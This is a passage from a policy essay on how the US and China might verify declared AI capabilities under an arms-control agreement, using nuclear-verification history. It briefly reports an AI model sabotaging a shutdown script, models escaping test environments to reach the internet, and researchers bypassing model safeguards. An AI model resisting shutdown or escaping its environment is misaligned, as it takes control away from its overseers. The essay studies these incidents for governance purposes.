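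The United States and China would probably face less danger of attack than Iran did. Both have nuclear weapons, which should deter open bombing. The American AI industry is large and spread over many sites and companies, so destroying a few buildings would not cripple it. Mueller thinks China might not want to stop an American project, because it could let the United States do the expensive pioneering, steal the results and put them to better use. Covert sabotage is still possible and is hard to deter when the victim cannot prove who did it, but attacks small enough to deny tend to do less damage. A country with one large AI centre and no nuclear weapons would be much closer to Iran's position.

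Fearon's argument also weakens the case for sabotage, since a state has less reason to risk war over AGI if its nuclear weapons will still protect it. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe. If they believe a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, they may attack even if Fearon is right.

### Why a developer would show its strength

No nuclear weapons programme has had to attract customers. AI companies need customers and investors, so they usually gain by looking strong. Mueller worries that they exaggerate, because claims about the power of AGI attract investment but frighten rival governments. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-6 Astra with the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

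Developers have also reported dangerous capabilities when doing so brought restrictions, which suggests that they won't always understate them. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest level on its own scale of hacking ability, although this meant restricting who could use those abilities. But a high rating also advertises a model, and outside testers might have contradicted a lower one, so the decision does not show whether a company would report such a capability if it had neither of these reasons to do so.

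AI developers may, however, disclose less about what their models can do if they come to expect export-control demands like the one Anthropic received. According to the journal version of Dodge and Hochberg's article, the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026 demanding that it treat its latest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. Dodge and Hochberg report that the letter was supposedly a response to Amazon researchers who had bypassed the models' safeguards.

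A treaty limit would sharpen the conflict. Suppose a model earns $1 billion for every 10 points it can score on a test, and an agreement bans any model that can score above 70. A company whose model can score 80 would earn nothing if it reported the truth. If it reported 69, it could sell the model and earn $8 billion, because customers pay for what the model can do. But the company would have to hide from inspectors a capability that its customers could see, and inspectors could buy access to the model too.

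Public release is therefore one of the best protections against understatement, and nothing like it exists for nuclear weapons, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) points out. But it protects only against lies about the version on sale. A company can sell a restricted version and keep a stronger one, and if an agreement barred the sale of the stronger one, the company would lose its main reason to advertise what that version can do.

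Staff are another check, because AI researchers can change employers and talk to journalists in a way that Soviet weapons scientists could not. If 300 people know a secret and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will reveal it that year.

A developer or state that has fallen behind may instead overstate its capabilities, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles, to attract investment or get better terms in a negotiation. Buyers can't test an unreleased model as they can a public one, so they have to take claims about it on trust. An inflated claim can backfire by persuading the leading state that it has no time for restraint.

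### When a government takes over

Most of these checks depend on private companies leading AI development. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project. Such a programme would have no customers and could raise money without publishing results. It could choose its staff and punish anyone who talked. If these controls cut each person's yearly chance of revealing the secret to 0.05 per cent, the chance of a leak among 300 people within a year would fall from 78 to 14 per cent.

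Katzke and Futerman think a government could not keep a superintelligence project secret, because of the enormous data centres it would need. That may be true of the project's existence, but a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the model inside is mediocre or the best in the world, and a state that wanted to avoid sabotage would care most about hiding the model's capabilities.

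Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial pressure to keep breakthroughs public. Their evidence includes Anthropic's 2024 announcement that it had put its Claude model on a top-secret government system to test whether the model would reveal nuclear information. This example shows that a company may disclose that it is doing classified work, but not that it would disclose the findings. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that visible commercial AI work could serve as cover for military uses, as vaccine production did for the Soviet biological weapons programme.

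A government may not need to take over an AI company fully to hide what its models can do. The company could sell one model to the public and build a more capable one for the government under a secret contract. It would still want to look strong to investors, but the public model could be enough to satisfy them. If its engineers changed jobs, their new employers might never learn which project the engineers had worked on.

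### What a government may not know

Governments ran the secret nuclear programmes and generally knew what they had built. An AI declaration would depend on information from companies, and the leading AI companies may well know more about their models than any official. Nuclear power companies also supply figures that their governments pass on to the IAEA, but a government's own laboratories understand uranium at least as well as a utility does.

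AI companies may also not know enough about their models to report their capabilities accurately, as OpenAI's early low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Panda and LaRoche, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the news site Minval published in Russian, mention recent reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their most advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The companies had presumably not foreseen everything these models could do.

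A declaration passes through several hands, and an error at any stage makes it false. Suppose that a developer correctly measures its model 80 per cent of the time, tells its government the truth 90 per cent of the time, and the government passes on the truth 90 per cent of the time. If these are independent, a declaration is reliable with a probability of only

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

About 35 per cent of declarations could then be false, but the government would have lied in only 10 per cent of cases. If inspectors found an error and assumed that the government had lied, they would be wrong more than two times in three. A government that did lie could blame the company.

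Dodge and Hochberg add that negotiators may have to treat AI models as actors in their own right. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow it. The experiment was contrived, and interfering with a script is different from hiding an ability. Still, if a model can work against its operator's instructions, the operator cannot vouch for it as fully as for a stockpile of plutonium.

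### Who expects whom to cheat

Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They write that Beijing "intends to cheat". They argue that China favours AI arms control because American companies would obey the rules, which American courts enforce, while the Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They cite the Soviet Union and Germany after the Treaty of Versailles as precedents.

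The precedents only partly support them. They say themselves that other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond, so detection did not fail. The Soviet Union complied better on missiles than on biological weapons, which suggests that a hostile state will cheat where it expects to escape detection. This makes verification more important rather than pointless.

Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is almost impossible, because nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They note that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the article that makes this claim, after a conversation with one of them. Harack et al. and Baker et al. have proposed ways to check computing time, though many of these are untested. Dodge and Hochberg propose denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which also requires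 tracking chips. They concede that current controls leak. They cite a Reuters review of more than fifty tender documents that found at least eleven Chinese entities trying to use restricted chips through cloud services, without importing any hardware.

Chinese official texts describe the problem very differently. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The 2021 and 2023 texts contain principles but no offer to open Chinese laboratories to inspectors, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. But they suggest how Beijing might justify refusing an agreement that left American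 chip controls in place.

Some Chinese experts have been more specific about deception. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement on lines that AI should not cross. One was that no AI system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about its dangerous capabilities. This line concerns deception by models, and a scientist could support it without objecting to a government hiding a capability.

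China has its own reasons to be suspicious. Dodge and Hochberg note that the United States is publicly committed to winning the AI race, and they recommend that the United States seek an advantage and deny its rivals the technology. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted China's declarations only to learn what to block next.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

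Panda and LaRoche's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for AI. The article rejects the comparison for two reasons. Inspectors can track nuclear material more easily than any input to AI, and AI comes from private companies that move faster than regulators and supply almost every part of the economy.

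They also think admirers of the nuclear system give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, while Sweden and Switzerland were put off by the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb enough to withstand pressure, and got it. In AI, the two states with the strongest motive to continue are also the two most powerful, so nobody can press them as the United States pressed South Korea.

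LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This matters for declarations because a government cannot give a rival a truthful account unless it can get one from its own companies.

Vaynman and Volpe reject an IAEA for general-purpose models but find a useful precedent in how the nuclear powers cooperated. The leading states agreed on rules that suited them and penalized others for breaking them. Companies may accept such rules for commercial reasons. American chemical firms backed the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. The threat of exclusion could also give AI companies a reason to report honestly, as long as they valued access to the market more than what they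 were hiding.

The nuclear record is a better guide to governments' motives than to what inspectors could find. A government's fear of attack, or of what inspectors might learn, does not depend on whether it is hiding uranium or software. The commercial motives to misreport AI capabilities have no close nuclear precedent, and they weaken as a project becomes more secretive and military.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other uses of AI, and aims to identify measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept. Few companies would lose business from such measures. But nuclear command systems are among the last things a government would let a rival inspect, and no customers or investors would press it to disclose what its AI can do.

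## How much hidden capability an agreement can tolerate

No arms-control agreement has caught every violation, so governments that sign one have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Each number was a government's political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

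The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

An invented example shows how much the four extra inspections might have helped. Suppose that 70 unexplained tremors occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they inspect one. With seven inspections they have a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and with three they have a 20 per cent chance. If the testing continues at this rate for three years, the chances rise to 80 and 49 per cent. A state that needed only one test would probably escape detection with either number of inspections, but one that needed a long series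 to develop a new weapon would run a serious risk of being caught even with three a year.

### Violations that matter

American officials later turned this kind of reasoning into a standard. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that "effective" verification of the INF Treaty meant being able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. The Carter administration had used much the same test and called it "adequate" verification. Under this standard, inspectors can miss small violations, but even finding every violation is not enough if they find them too late.

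Whether a violation is militarily significant depends on what the agreement permits. Suppose two states each have the permitted number of warheads, and one fires all of its own first. Each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying one of the other state's warheads.

| Warheads permitted to each side | Victim's warheads left if the attacker had complied | Victim's warheads left if the attacker had hidden ten more |
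|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | Neither side is armed | None, against an attacker with ten |

Ten hidden warheads barely change how many warheads the victim can retaliate with if the limit is 100, but they give the cheater a monopoly if the limit is zero. Real arsenals are harder to destroy than this example assumes, because submarines at sea are hard to find, so ten extra warheads would matter even less beside a large permitted force.

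A lower limit increases the gain from a given violation (the G in the detection threshold G/(G + L)), so inspectors need a better chance of finding it. The United States and Russia allowed each other 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until their last treaty expired in February 2026, and either could have failed to detect ten extra warheads without much military harm. The IAEA mostly inspects states that are allowed no bombs, which is one reason it plans around a single bomb's worth of material.

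The level of an AI limit has a similar effect. The hidden data centre in the earlier example, with 29,000 chips, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the lead this gives a violator, in years of progress, is

lead = log(hidden run ÷ largest permitted run) / log 3

| Largest permitted run | Size of the hidden run by comparison | Violator's lead |
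|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | One tenth | None |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 times | 2.1 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 times | 4.2 years |

The table assumes that neither side kept a larger model from before the agreement. A hidden site would be pointless under the highest limit, because its owner could lawfully train a larger model. Under the lowest limit, which Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to find almost every such site. A high limit would be easier to verify but would permit the models their proposal is meant to prevent.

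### Daley's reference case

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on chips covered by the agreement, and would let monitors follow the run. An undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Other countries that host the relevant chips would also have to cooperate.

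Neither side would have to stop developing AI. Daley assumes that both want warning of what the other is doing, but says he has not shown this. He draws three cautionary lessons from the history of arms control.

Monitoring involves the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. A monitor who checks whether a run stayed below the threshold might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centres do national-security work. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", so that the technology itself separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what its rival collected and kept. He admits that it is conjecture whether anyone can do this against a hostile state.

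He also warns that improvements in monitoring can improve spying. Software that detects a forbidden run could also infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a series of harmless-looking reports, or the reliability of a country's computers from the pattern of their failures. A state has to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from the data it shares today.

Finally, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to warn that instruments cannot settle how much verification is enough. A state could in principle muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the technique's usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. In the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the technique would be and what would happen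 to a state caught trying it. Daley expects the same quarrel over compute. Negotiators would have to decide how small a secret training run monitors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, how to count a run divided among several companies, and when better training methods had made the compute threshold obsolete. A threshold on training compute would also miss new abilities that a model can gain when its owner lets it compute for longer before it answers.

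### Whether better monitoring can hurt

Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying shares less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand closer checks, which increases the fear of spying. So an improvement in one part of verification can make another part harder.

Suppose an agreement needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and the inspected state can tolerate revealing 30 secrets of equal value. Each unit of access adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection and reveals four secrets. The agreement then needs six units of access, which is within the seven and a half the state can tolerate.

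| Change | Access needed | Access tolerated | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Better software: 15 points and 6 secrets per unit | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Better software: 15 points and 8 secrets per unit | 4 | 3.75 | No |
| Old software, but politicians demand 90 per cent | 9 | 7.5 | No |

Better software prevents an agreement only if it helps spies more than inspectors. If it helps both equally, the only change is that both need less access.

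The nuclear record contains more examples of better monitoring making agreement easier. The United States lowered its demand for inspections under a test ban from twenty a year to seven, partly because advances in seismology left fewer tremors unexplained. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant made the INF Treaty easier to accept. But seismometers and radiation sensors each measure one physical quantity, while the records of an AI data centre contain much more information. Daley's loop is therefore a real danger for AI, though the nuclear history gives little reason to think it is inevitable.

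To slow it, he suggests that technical experts could measure how much each monitoring method reveals through repeated use and in combination with other data. Researchers have reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, though not against a state. Experts from both sides could also test possible evasions under conditions agreed in advance, so that politicians could not raise a new hypothetical each time a deal was close. An international Group of Scientific Experts did comparable work for the eventual ban on all nuclear tests, but it took two decades. Panda and McKeon also want technical work to start before a political opening appears, and propose an exchange between verification experts.

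### Decisive leads and fading ones

The American standard depends on having time to respond. If inspectors take D months to discover a violation and the other side takes R months to answer it, an agreement protects that side only when

D + R < W

where W is the number of months the violator needs to turn its secret into a lasting advantage. Suppose that detection takes four months and a response eight. If Fearon is right that AGI would mainly improve a country's arms industry, W might be several years, and the agreement works comfortably. If a model became decisive as soon as a 100-day training run ended, W would be little more than three months. Even instant detection would then leave too little time for the response.

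For this reason Daley wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run. If inspectors find a run after the owner has copied the model, they supply, in his words, "information, not a warning". He also wants the parties to agree beforehand on graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets.

When a small lead is decisive, the leading state also has less reason to sign an agreement. A warning would help its rival catch up, so the leader might refuse monitoring even if the rival welcomed it. The leader might still agree if, as Katzke and Futerman expect, it feared war or losing control of its own system more than it valued winning.

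If leads fade, a hidden six-month advantage leaves the other side behind for only six months, which it may be able to bear. Each side then has less to gain from hiding capabilities and less to lose from declaring them. An agreement could tolerate the most hidden capability in this case, but a cap would also be less necessary as protection against a dominant rival. It might still be worth having to reduce accidents. Someone who thinks that one sufficiently capable model could escape human control would tolerate very little hidden capability whether or not leads fade, because the danger would not depend on who was ahead.

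### Worst cases and growing violations

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification helps governments avoid planning for the worst case, even though an opponent of any agreement can imagine a violation bad enough to make it worthless. They concede that avoiding such planning is hard, and note that the fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning. But uncertainty about a rival is harmful too. In the late 1950s American leaders feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was already building up its own force when satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Without an agreement, a rival may lawfully build whatever it likes in secret, so the buildup that opponents fear is still possible and governments know less about it.

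Hawks answer that violations grow when nobody punishes them, and Russia's breach of the INF Treaty supports this view. American officials say that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States made the accusation public in 2014. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missiles, and the treaty ended in 2019. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty's range limit. The interwar record is less clear, since it shows some growth but not much. *Bismarck* was 19 per cent over its declared weight, and for a later, larger battleship the German navy considered false figures that would have hidden an excess of 20 to 31 per cent.

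Small excesses add up if each becomes the baseline for the next. A state that started at the limit and went 5 per cent further each year would be 63 per cent over it after ten years. In 1992 James Baker, the US secretary of state, added to Nitze's standard that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. An AI agreement could detect such patterns by always measuring against the original limit and adding up small discrepancies, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Detecting them would not have saved the INF Treaty, because the United States knew of the violation for years and could not make Russia stop.

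Other sceptics reject the idea of a tolerable margin for AI. NIPP, the think tank where Dodge works, argues that states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy, and that methods for counting and capping weapons were never meant for these (NIPP 2026). Daley partly agrees, since he treats compute as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability. The objection is stronger against a cap than against an agreement to give warning.

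### Agreements that ask for less

Under Daley's warning agreement, a state that hid a training run would gain only surprise, because it could have trained the same model openly. Under a cap, it would gain a model that its rival is not allowed to have. States are therefore usually less tempted to cheat on a warning agreement than on a cap, so the warning agreement can work with weaker verification.

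Confidence-building measures require even less. In War on the Rocks (2026), Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on ways to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. In 1987 they created centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. In 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

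Such measures tolerate any amount of hidden capability, because nobody has promised to reveal it. They are also easy to abandon. The Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind, calls for states to share information about their armed forces, and Russia stopped doing so in 2023. Lonergan still thinks that well-designed measures are better than none, and that a state's departure from expected behaviour may give early warning of worse to come.

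A notification system for AI incidents would work similarly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

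Even this much disclosure could tempt a government to understate what happened, because a rival that reads about an agent escaping and breaking into a hospital's network also learns what the agent can do. A government would have the most reason to report an intrusion when the victim was likely to discover it anyway and might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

### The US–China dialogue

Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first dialogue on AI between the United States and China in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents (Chinese announcement in Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The American side calls the dialogue the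 "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Lonergan notes that the arrangement has no verification or enforcement and limits neither country's AI, so it is not arms control.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Common methods could help each government interpret the other's test scores, but not find a model that its owner never submitted for testing. An investment manager also quoted there asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Chan thought an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

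Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips abroad. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent described a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program gave an order, so a violation might become apparent only after an attack, if at all.

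The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
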